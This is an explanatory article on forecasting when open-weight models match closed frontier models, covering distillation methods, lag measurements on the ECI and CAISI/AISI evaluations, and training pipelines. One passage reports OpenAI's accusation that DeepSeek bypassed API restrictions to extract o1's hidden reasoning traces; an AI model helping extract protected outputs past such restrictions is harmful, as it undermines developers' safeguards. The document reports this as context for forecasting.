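# Forecasting when open-weight models match closed frontier systems from the gains of distillation

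## What does it mean for open models to match the frontier?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A closed model is available only through its developer's products or programming interface (API), or is used only inside the company. The most capable models have generally been closed, and the best open-weight models have trailed them by three to four months on average, according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research institute Epoch AI. Many developers of open-weight models train them partly on text written by stronger closed models, a practice loosely known as distillation. Forecasters would like to use the gains from this training to predict when open models will match closed ones, but the answer depends a great deal on what "match"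 means.

The frontier is the highest capability that any publicly known model has reached on some stated measure, whether or not that model is on general sale. Companies hold models for a while before announcing them, so the public frontier is a little behind what the leading companies have. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview, or an earlier version of it, six weeks before its launch in April 2026.

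Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In the strict sense of distillation, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If the teacher gives one word a probability of 70% and another 20%, the student learns both numbers. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, traces this sense to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In the loose sense, the student sees only the word the teacher produced and learns to predict it. Interconnects notes that companies selling access through an API do not expose the information the strict method needs, so outsiders who distil from a closed model use the loose one. The loose sense is not sharply defined, and many people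 would also include having the teacher grade the student's answers or clean up existing data.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 raised the question

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first model of this kind, only four months earlier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 used about a tenth as much computation as o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative, and describes a violent stock market reaction to R1. OpenAI then accused DeepSeek of bypassing the API's restrictions to extract o1's reasoning traces, the written-out thinking that OpenAI hid from users.

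After that accusation, there were two possible explanations for R1's scores, and they lead to different forecasts. If DeepSeek had mostly found cheaper methods of its own, it could continue without a teacher and perhaps pull ahead. But its progress would depend on having a better model to learn from if it had mostly learned from o1's outputs. R1's scores alone were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

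R1 also led many people to treat "open" and "Chinese" as the same thing. The categories overlap heavily because Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to release under open licences, as *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) observes. But Epoch AI's model table lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API, and lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 as open-weight. The French company Mistral also publishes weights. Headlines such as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* the US frontier mix the comparison of open and closed models with the comparison of Chinese and American ones. For recent models, this often makes little difference. The WeirdML analysis *how far behind are open models* found nearly the same lag back to July 2024 when it was repeated with Chinese open models only, though the Chinese-only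 lag was notably larger before that date. The two comparisons could give different results again if a leading Chinese developer closes its models or an American one opens them.

### A fixed level and a moving frontier

A forecast of when open models will match the frontier can be about a fixed level, such as when some open-weight model will do as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 through ChatGPT and its API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's scores on a range of tests. The forecast can also be about when the best open model will equal the best closed model of the same day. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the other.

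Open models can reach the level of today's best closed model without catching up to the frontier. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 160 on some index, the best open model scores 154, and both scores rise by 12 points a year. Open models reach 160 after six months, but by then the best closed model scores 166. When open models reach 166 six months later, the best closed model scores 172. A forecast that open models will match the current closed score in six months would be right every time, even though the gap stays at six points.

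Changing the pace of the open line affects the two forecasts very unequally.

| Open line's rise per year | Open models reach 160 after | The lines meet after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7.2 months | never |
| 12 points | 6.0 months | never |
| 13 points | 5.5 months | 6 years |
| 15 points | 4.8 months | 2 years |

The time open models take to reach a fixed level is the gap divided by the open line's slope. The time until the two lines meet is the gap divided by the difference between their slopes, so when that difference is small, a small error in either slope changes the result a lot. Raising the open line's slope from 13 to 15 points a year brings the date of reaching the fixed level forward by about three weeks and the date the lines meet forward by four years.

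Real trend lines behave the same way. scaling01 compared Chinese with American models (not open with closed) on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. The fitted Chinese line reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score in 2027, but it never crosses the American line. scaling01's lines do cross on a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so whether the trends predict a catch-up depends on the index used.

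The frontier has also moved since GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks and reported that it scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multi-step professional work, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

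Published claims about open models catching up use different targets. *are open models catching up*, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, finds that the time open models take to reach the first closed model of an era halves with each generation. That target stays fixed within each era while closed developers keep improving their models, so open models could reach it very quickly and still have a lasting gap to the newest closed model. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* instead uses the moving frontier as its target.

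Epoch AI thinks that distilling a rival's model mainly helps a developer catch up with the frontier, and that only new methods or better data of its own give it a chance to overtake. Interconnects is less categorical. It recalls a time when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to distillation from Opus inside the company. So a student can beat its teacher, but Anthropic owned both models and could choose when to distill and what data to use. An outside developer has to work from whatever the API returns, usually after the teacher's owner has started on a successor. Interconnects considers it unlikely that Chinese models would pass the American frontier through distillation.

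### Looking backward and looking forward

The gap between open and closed models can be measured in points or in months. Haselhorst, a blogger, plots the best ECI score to date for open and for closed models and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the two curves. A lag in months can be backward-looking, meaning the time since a closed model first reached an open model's current level, or forward-looking, meaning the time an open model will need to reach the current frontier.

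OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 matched several of its benchmark scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. WeirdML's *how far behind are open models* distinguishes two ways to date this lag. It is forward-looking when measured from September 2024, when nobody could have known how long it would be, and backward-looking when measured from January 2025, when anyone could calculate it from the two release dates.

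The team assigns each lag to the release date of the open model to avoid a statistical bias. At any moment, closed models have reached some scores that open models have not, and no one can yet say how long those gaps will last. A list of recent forward-looking lags would include only the scores that open models matched quickly, so it would make open models look faster than they are. Backward-looking lags avoid this bias but leave out the part of the frontier that open models have not matched. In June 2026, for example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 had matched the closed GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with both scoring about 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not measure how long open models would take to gain those nine points.

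If both trends are straight lines, the backward-looking lag, which we can observe, equals the forward-looking lag, which we want to estimate, only when the slopes are equal. The backward-looking lag is the gap divided by the slope of the closed line, and the forward-looking lag is the gap divided by the slope of the open line. In the example above, if open models gain 10 points a year and closed models gain 12, the backward-looking lag is 6 months and the forward-looking lag is 7.2 months. A year later, they have grown to 8 and 9.6 months.

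Distillation gives a further reason for the two to differ, because part of the follower's speed comes from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) works this out for a leader that halts. The follower closes the gap G at a speed of a + δG, where a is its own research and δG is diffusion, everything it picks up from a leader who is still ahead. Let u be the ratio of diffusion to own research when the halt begins. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the time it needs to catch up, divided by its old backward-looking lag, is

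(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

This ratio is close to 1 when diffusion hardly matters and grows without limit as diffusion comes to dominate. As the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader and slows to the speed of its own research. A follower with a lag of six months that needs twelve to catch up would have a u of about 3.9, meaning that some 80% of its initial speed came from diffusion. These inputs are proposals by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describe a generic leader and follower, not open models specifically. Under the formula, the more a developer has relied on diffusion, the more its past lag understates the time it needs to reach a leader that has stopped advancing.

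### From a test score to a date

Forecasts based on distillation depend on several inferences. A student model trained on a teacher's outputs scores higher on a test. The forecaster treats this as a gain in general capability, converts that gain into an equivalent amount of computation or number of months, and then derives a date. Any of these inferences can be wrong, and an early error affects every later step.

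A model's gain on a benchmark may overstate its improvement in ability, because test questions can leak into training data and developers can tune a model to the kind of question a popular benchmark contains. The WeirdML team found that open models were roughly twice as far behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, as on public ones, and suspects some mix of these two causes. Other factors could explain part of the difference. To keep their questions private, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores, and some closed developers have had access to supposedly private questions.

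A real gain on one test may be weak evidence of general capability. When Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company reported that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks. scaling01 counted 24 of the 35 that tested vision or work as an agent, and none that seriously tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model seven months older. The evidence in a later PYMNTS article, *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, included a win for Kimi K3.1 Pro over GPT-6 Astra on one financial research benchmark. Distillation makes this unevenness more likely, since a developer can collect a teacher's outputs in one area and improve a model sharply there without improving it much elsewhere. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) similarly objects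 to treating the gap as a single "distance" because the number hides which capabilities it covers.

Converting capability into computation is difficult for a different reason, which is that the result depends on the test. The conversion usually uses a compute multiplier, the factor by which a method cuts the computation needed to reach a given capability. In Epoch AI's analysis of smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the reduction in pre-training computation was several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and several orders of magnitude on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Turning such a factor into months requires a growth rate. Suppose the computation behind frontier models grows fivefold a year. A threefold reduction then equals ln 3 / ln 5 of a year, about eight months, while a hundredfold reduction equals nearly three years. The same student model could thus appear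 to have gained eight months on one test and nearly three years on another. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the reduction for broad capability is several-fold, and Interconnects doubts that the benefit can easily be expressed as a time gap at all.

Even a correct multiplier measures only how much distillation raises the level of open models, not how fast they improve. If every generation of students gets the same boost from its teachers, the open trend line is higher than it would otherwise be but still parallel to the closed one. To predict that the lines will meet, a forecaster needs evidence that the boost is growing or that open developers are gaining on closed ones in some other way.

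The last link, from months to a calendar date, depends on what companies decide. A closed developer can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers, which removes the teacher for distillation. A developer of open models can stop publishing weights, so a model that matches the frontier may exist without being open. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in July 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 through an API only. Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run path of open models as a question more of economics than of ability. Measuring the gains from distillation cannot show whether a company will keep paying to train a model that it gives away.

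## How far behind are open models, and how is the lag measured?

Published estimates put open models three to ten months behind closed ones. The estimates vary partly because open models trail further in some kinds of work than in others. The rest of the variation comes from measurement choices, such as which tests to use and how close two scores must be to count as equal.

### How the ECI turns many tests into one score

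No single test can track the frontier for long. An easy test stops separating the best models once they all score near 100%, and a hard one cannot separate older models that all score near zero. For the ECI, Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then looks for the values that best reproduce all the known results. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

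σ(a(C − D)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. Because the fit estimates all the difficulties together, Epoch AI can compare two models that have few tests in common. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 fix the scale.

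New results change the fit for every model, so a model's score can change even when the model has not. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.2 points in Epoch AI's October 2025 table and 147.3 in its May 2026 table. By Epoch AI's estimates, the closed frontier has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year, so this three-point difference is equivalent to about two and a half months of progress. Comparing an open model's score from one table with a closed model's score from another can make the estimated lag wrong by that much.

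### Three months, then four

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For this estimate, Epoch plotted the record scores of open and closed models over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines across all score levels that both had reached. The average vertical distance, or gap in score, was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied a lot over the period and once disappeared, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

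Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate is that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months and 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

The two estimates, three months and then four, are weak evidence that the lag grew. They were calculated differently, the first by averaging over score levels and the second by averaging over days. The second also covers only five months, in which only a handful of open models held the record, while the first covers almost three years. Four months is also well within the first estimate's interval.

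The same index also shows Chinese models lagging American ones by an average of seven months. Epoch AI found that this gap had ranged from 4 to 14 months since 2023 and said it closely resembled the gap between open and closed models. But the average is twice the October estimate of 3.5 months. One likely reason is that Llama, which is open but not Chinese, was ahead of Chinese models for part of the period. Another is that the comparison of countries uses a stricter rule for ties. It counts two models as equal only if their scores are within one point of each other, while the comparisons of open and closed models allow any difference that is not statistically significant.

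### Kimi K2.6 as an example

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 in the May table. The first closed model to score higher was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45. The backward-looking lag is therefore five months.

However, the score of 151.6 is an estimate, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. If the true score were at the lower end, the lag would be 8.4 months, because GPT-5 passed that value on 7 August 2025. At the upper end there would be no lag, because the score would be higher than that of GPT-5.4 Pro, the leading closed model on sale when the open model was released.

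A range from zero to eight months exaggerates the uncertainty, though, because it comes from varying K2.6's score while holding every other score fixed. The errors in the scores are correlated because the models took many of the same tests, so a change in the estimated difficulty of one test shifts several scores together. The intervals in Epoch AI's table seem to reflect these shared errors. The upper end is above the central estimate by 7.7 points for K2.6, 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.6 for GPT-5. If K2.6's true score is 159, Gemini 3 Pro's is probably about 161, and the lag between them hardly changes.

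Epoch AI uses resampling to judge whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. It draws benchmark results at random from the full set, refits the index to each draw, and compares the two models within the same draw, so that shared errors largely cancel. Epoch AI counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the draws.

This rule favors open models because a model that loses 94 of 100 draws still counts as level. Under the rule, K2.6 may well be level with both Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2. Its lag would then start on 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out with scores above 155, and would be 2.4 months instead of five. The rule also shortens the lag for models with few test results, since noisy scores win more draws by chance. The four-month average is therefore closer to the shortest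 lag the data allow than to a central estimate.

Requiring a strictly higher score makes the measured lag too sensitive to tiny differences. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, scores 149.94 points to GPT-5's 150.00, so under a strict rule it is eight months behind. Scoring 0.1 points higher would have cut its lag by at least two months. The strict rule raises Epoch AI's average lag from four months to six.

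### Why eight points is only four months

At 14 to 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points should be worth 6.4 to 6.9 months. The measured lag is four.

One possible explanation is that closed records rise in jumps, while a straight trend line passes through every score in between. The first closed model to pass a given level usually overshoots it, as Gemini 3 Pro overshot K2.6's level by almost two points, and tends to be released after the trend line reaches that level. The lag is therefore shorter when measured from that model's release than from the date the trend line reached the level.

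Jumps also distort the gap in points. On its release day, K2.6 was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, or about five months of progress at the usual pace, which matched its measured lag. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35 points. The gap widened to 7.8 points, or more than six months of progress, although the lag had grown by only three days.

Over a long period these distortions should mostly cancel. On a chart of score against time, the record scores of closed and open models form two staircases with an area between them. Dividing this area by the time elapsed gives the average gap in points, and dividing it by the number of points gained gives the average lag. The average gap divided by the average lag therefore equals the slope of the trend, however uneven the steps are. The argument is only approximate for averages taken over days, and five months is a short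 period, but it suggests that jumps alone are unlikely to explain the difference between six and a half months and four.

The rule for ties accounts for most of the difference. Epoch AI's strict version gives a lag of six months, so only a few weeks of the difference are left for jumps and chance to explain. The October 2025 estimate has the same mismatch. The closed frontier rose by about 24 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so a 7-point gap equaled more than eight months of progress, but the measured lag was only 3.5 months. That estimate also counted statistical ties as catching up. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126.

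Forecasters can accidentally mix the two rules. Dividing a gap in points by a slope uses strict scores, so the six-month figure is the right comparison for the answer.

### Public tests, private tests and CAISI's eight months

Weaknesses in a test also affect any index that includes it. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

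A comparison of 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, found that open models were about 8 to 10 months behind on the private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. The comparison sets score levels on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each level. About 110 crossings were usable. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

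Part of the difference may come from subject matter, because all three benchmarks classed as reasoning tests are private. If open models are particularly weak at reasoning, that would look the same as an effect of privacy. The comparison also required many judgements about which crossings to accept, because few benchmarks have results for every important model.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026. CAISI compares Chinese with American models, but since V4 is open and the leading American models are closed, the figure also works as a measure of the lag between open and closed models. DeepSeek's own results put V4 near Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI placed it near GPT-5, which was eight months old.

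CAISI's scale is similar to the ECI but simpler. It models single questions instead of whole benchmarks, and it has no slope parameter, so a model of capability θ solves a question of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). On this scale, V4 scores 800, Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on a typical task are about fourteen times V4's.

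Most of V4's deficit comes from a few tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | no result |

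V4 is 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 behind on PortBench, the private one, for which CAISI wrote the tasks itself. The larger gap on PortBench does not necessarily show contamination specific to open models, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, has almost the same two scores as V4. PortBench may instead be better at separating strong models from middling ones. V4 is also well behind on the cyber test, even though that test's challenges are public.

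The eight-month estimate is open to other objections. CAISI weights its five domains equally, so the one published test of abstract reasoning counts as much as three mathematics contests on which V4 scores 96% or more. A different weighting would give a different lag. Outsiders cannot rerun the private tests, and CAISI estimated V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. However, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to rule out a faulty set-up. These steps make it unlikely that careless testing lowered V4's scores, but they do not show which mix of tests best represents general capability.

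### Six lags for one model

Several groups have tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. They include CAISI, which published its results in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which looked only at cyber capabilities. Because the open model and its release date are the same in each case, differences between the lags they report must come from the tests and how the testers matched scores.

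| Measure | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding claim | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, longer cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

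Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, reports the shortest lag. CAISI agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it scored 42%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6, a closed model older than the ones Z.ai named. The lag also seems to depend on the length of the task. In AISI's two figures, GLM-5.2 was more than two months further behind on cyber ranges, where a model has to carry an attack through many steps, than on narrow tasks.

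CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 to about six for GLM-5.2, but the tests also changed. The GLM-5.2 assessment didn't include abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak areas. On the tests used for both models, GLM-5.2 was only slightly better, and on PortBench it scored two points lower than V4, well within the margin of error. The change of tests may therefore explain much of the apparent catch-up.

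Test settings can make the measured lag larger or smaller. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI also tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, while the versions sold to the public refuse some cyber requests. This is the right choice for measuring what closed developers have achieved, but a comparison of what an ordinary customer can get from each model would probably show a smaller lag in cyber.

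### Cyber capabilities and the jump of April 2026

Cybersecurity has the most independent measurements of the lag. AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, after earlier internal evaluations had found 6 to 10 months. A separate study estimated the length of task each model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert would need. It used 291 tasks, with times calibrated by ten security professionals. The study found that the open-weight GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind, according to 4o4 AI, which relays a summary from Jack Clark's newsletter.

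The most recent measurement gives the least support to the idea that the lag is shrinking. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber version of the ECI, performed at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. This is not enough to conclude that AISI's trend has reversed, because the two institutes use different tests. Outside cyber, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in September 2026 on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

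GLM-5.2's four-month lag on narrow cyber tasks does not reflect a large recent jump at the frontier. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched a closed model from February. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57.

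### When the clock starts

Epoch AI's second reason why its estimate of the lag may be too short is that closed developers hold back some models, and the index covers only models with enough public test results.

Even for a model on general sale, it can be unclear which date to count a lag from. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2025, scores just below o3 in the May table. By scores alone, it was 7.5 months behind counting from o3's release and 11.4 months behind counting from the announcement, though the version OpenAI announced may not have been the one it later sold. The release date makes sense for someone who wants to buy or use a model. A forecaster interested in how long open developers take to reproduce an advance would want the announcement date, but models that never leave the company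 may have no public date.

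## How is a model trained on another model's outputs?

A developer can have the student match the teacher's probabilities, imitate text the teacher wrote, or write its own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for that text. Imitating the teacher's text is distillation in the loose sense, the kind outsiders use on closed models.

In the formulas below, x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t of an answer, and y_{<t} is the tokens before it. The teacher assigns probability q(k | x, y_{<t}) to token k coming next, and the student assigns it p(k | x, y_{<t}).

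### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) aimed to compress large, slow models into small ones that take little compute to run. They pointed out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For a picture of a BMW, an image classifier may give "garbage truck" a low probability, but "carrot" a far lower one. A small model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't get this information.

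For a language model, the student minimises

−Σ_t Σ_k q(k | x, y_{<t}) log p(k | x, y_{<t}).

The inner sum covers every token in the vocabulary, and the outer sum covers every position in the text. This quantity, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

Suppose the student is predicting the word after "The soup is too" from a three-word vocabulary, and starts by giving each word a probability of one third. Each training step changes the raw score used to compute each word's probability, in proportion to the target probability minus the student's. The targets are the teacher's three probabilities if the student is trained on the teacher's full distribution, or 1 for "hot" and 0 for the others if it is trained only on the word "hot".

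| Next word | Teacher | Student | Change from full distribution | Change from the word "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.33 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| salty | 0.29 | 0.33 | −0.04 | −0.33 |
| blue | 0.01 | 0.33 | −0.32 | −0.33 |

Training on the full distribution teaches the student in one step that "salty" is a sensible continuation and "blue" is not, whereas training on the single word lowers the probability of both equally. Over many samples the teacher would also write "salty", and the average change would equal that from the full distribution. But estimating the 29% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,000 samples, and "blue" appears only once in a hundred. Real training text almost never repeats the same opening that often, although a student can pool what it learns from similar contexts.

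Hinton and his co-authors made small probabilities count for more by dividing the raw scores z by a temperature T before converting them:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Here i is the word in question and j runs over all the words. Raising T from 1 to 2 increases the probability of "blue" from 1% to about 7%. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors with ordinary training and 74 when it also matched a large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20, compared with 67 for the large network itself. Another student was trained without any images of 3s, yet it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test once the researchers corrected its overall bias against answering "3". It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

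Probability matching needs the probability of every token at every position, which in practice means having the teacher's weights. The two models also have to divide text into the same tokens, and Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that this is partly why the method does well inside a company's own model family. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions software that works across different sets of tokens, but such software still needs the teacher's probabilities.

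### Fine-tuning on the teacher's text

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the teacher writes an answer y and the student learns to predict it token by token, as if a person had written it. The student minimises

−Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_{<t}).

A token adds 0.7 to this loss if the student gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the student gave it 1%, so the tokens to which the student gave the lowest probabilities change the student most. Lambert derives the formula from the goal of matching the teacher's probabilities. Matching them over whole answers would require a sum over every answer the teacher could write, which is far too many to compute, so the formula approximates the sum with a single likely answer.

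Training a student model requires only the teacher's text, which can be split into the student's own tokens, so ordinary API access is enough. However, closed developers usually hide their models' reasoning traces, so outsiders see an answer without most of the reasoning behind it. Lambert says this has led developers to use open models as teachers more often, because anyone who runs an open model can see the whole trace.

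SFT has a weakness that grows with the length of the answer. In training, the student learns to predict each token from text written by the teacher, but in use it has to continue its own text. One wrong step can put it in a situation its training never covered, where further errors are more likely. If the student goes wrong with probability ε at each of L steps and never recovers, the expected number of wrong steps is roughly εL²/2. If it recovers at once, the expected number is εL. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and an error rate of 0.01%, that is about 50 wrong tokens without recovery and 0.1 with immediate recovery. The argument comes from research on imitation learning, and Lambert treats it as more of an analogy for language models, which learn probabilities instead of single correct actions.

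### Scoring text that the student wrote

On-policy distillation deals with this problem by training the student on its own text. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and the student minimises

E_{y∼p} Σ_t Σ_k p(k | x, y_{<t}) log [p(k | x, y_{<t}) / q(k | x, y_{<t})].

E_{y∼p} is the average over answers that the student generates. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student to the teacher, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because p weights each term, the loss mainly penalizes the student for generating text that the teacher would not. Probability matching weights the terms by q instead, so it penalizes the student for giving too little probability to text that the teacher might generate.

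A version that takes less compute uses only the token the student wrote and rewards it by log q − log p. In the soup example, the student would score +0.74 for "hot", −0.14 for "salty" and −3.5 for "blue".

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The small student model treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher model gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from what the student had already written.

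A developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the teacher did not generate. Even the version that uses the least compute requires one probability per token, but a closed model's ordinary interface returns only the text that the model generates. Any open-weight model that uses the same tokens as the student can serve as the teacher.

### Where a rival's text can enter the pipeline

Training a competitive model in 2026 takes many steps after pretraining, in which a model learns to continue text from the web, books and code. The first of these steps is to collect prompts. A rival's model can help by writing new prompts from a few examples. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks good prompts are now often harder to get than good answers, especially prompts that come with an environment in which a model can act and a program can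 check the result. For its open-weight model MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi built 90,000 coding tasks from real software problems and a system to set up the environments automatically. The set-up worked 70% of the time, according to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026).

The next step is to generate answers, and this is where a rival's outputs enter most directly. The lecture's figures for three public datasets show how the answers have changed:

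| Dataset | Prompts | Tokens | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | about 190 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 1 million | 500 million | about 500 |
| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | 1.2 million | 10 billion | about 8,300 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of prompts hardly grew, but the text per prompt grew about seventeenfold because OpenThoughts 3 contains reasoning traces. A closed interface that hides its reasoning traces therefore omits most of the text that makes up a modern fine-tuning set.

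Developers then filter the answers, for example by generating several for each prompt and keeping those that pass a check. According to Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this filtering and the choice of prompts are crucial to the result. The teacher at this stage can be the developer's own model rather than a rival's. Xiaomi used its own specialised models to generate the answers for its millions of fine-tuning examples.

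The filtered text can go into SFT or into midtraining, a phase between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses more carefully chosen data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a pipeline whose data and code are all public. The team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, included reasoning traces in a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned on longer traces. A rival's text can also enter training data by accident, because people post model outputs online. Microsoft set out to build a reasoning model without any reasoning traces in its training data, but Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, doubts that it removed them all.

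Fine-tuning comes near the start of post-training, so a new closed model can influence an open one only if it comes out early enough. Lambert thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have had much effect on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

### Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the teacher's answers with the student's own. DeepSeek trained the specialists for its V4 model with a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each prompt several times and each attempt i receives a reward r_i. In its standard form, the method then computes

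A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts solve a problem and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the successes get +1.7 and the failures −0.6.

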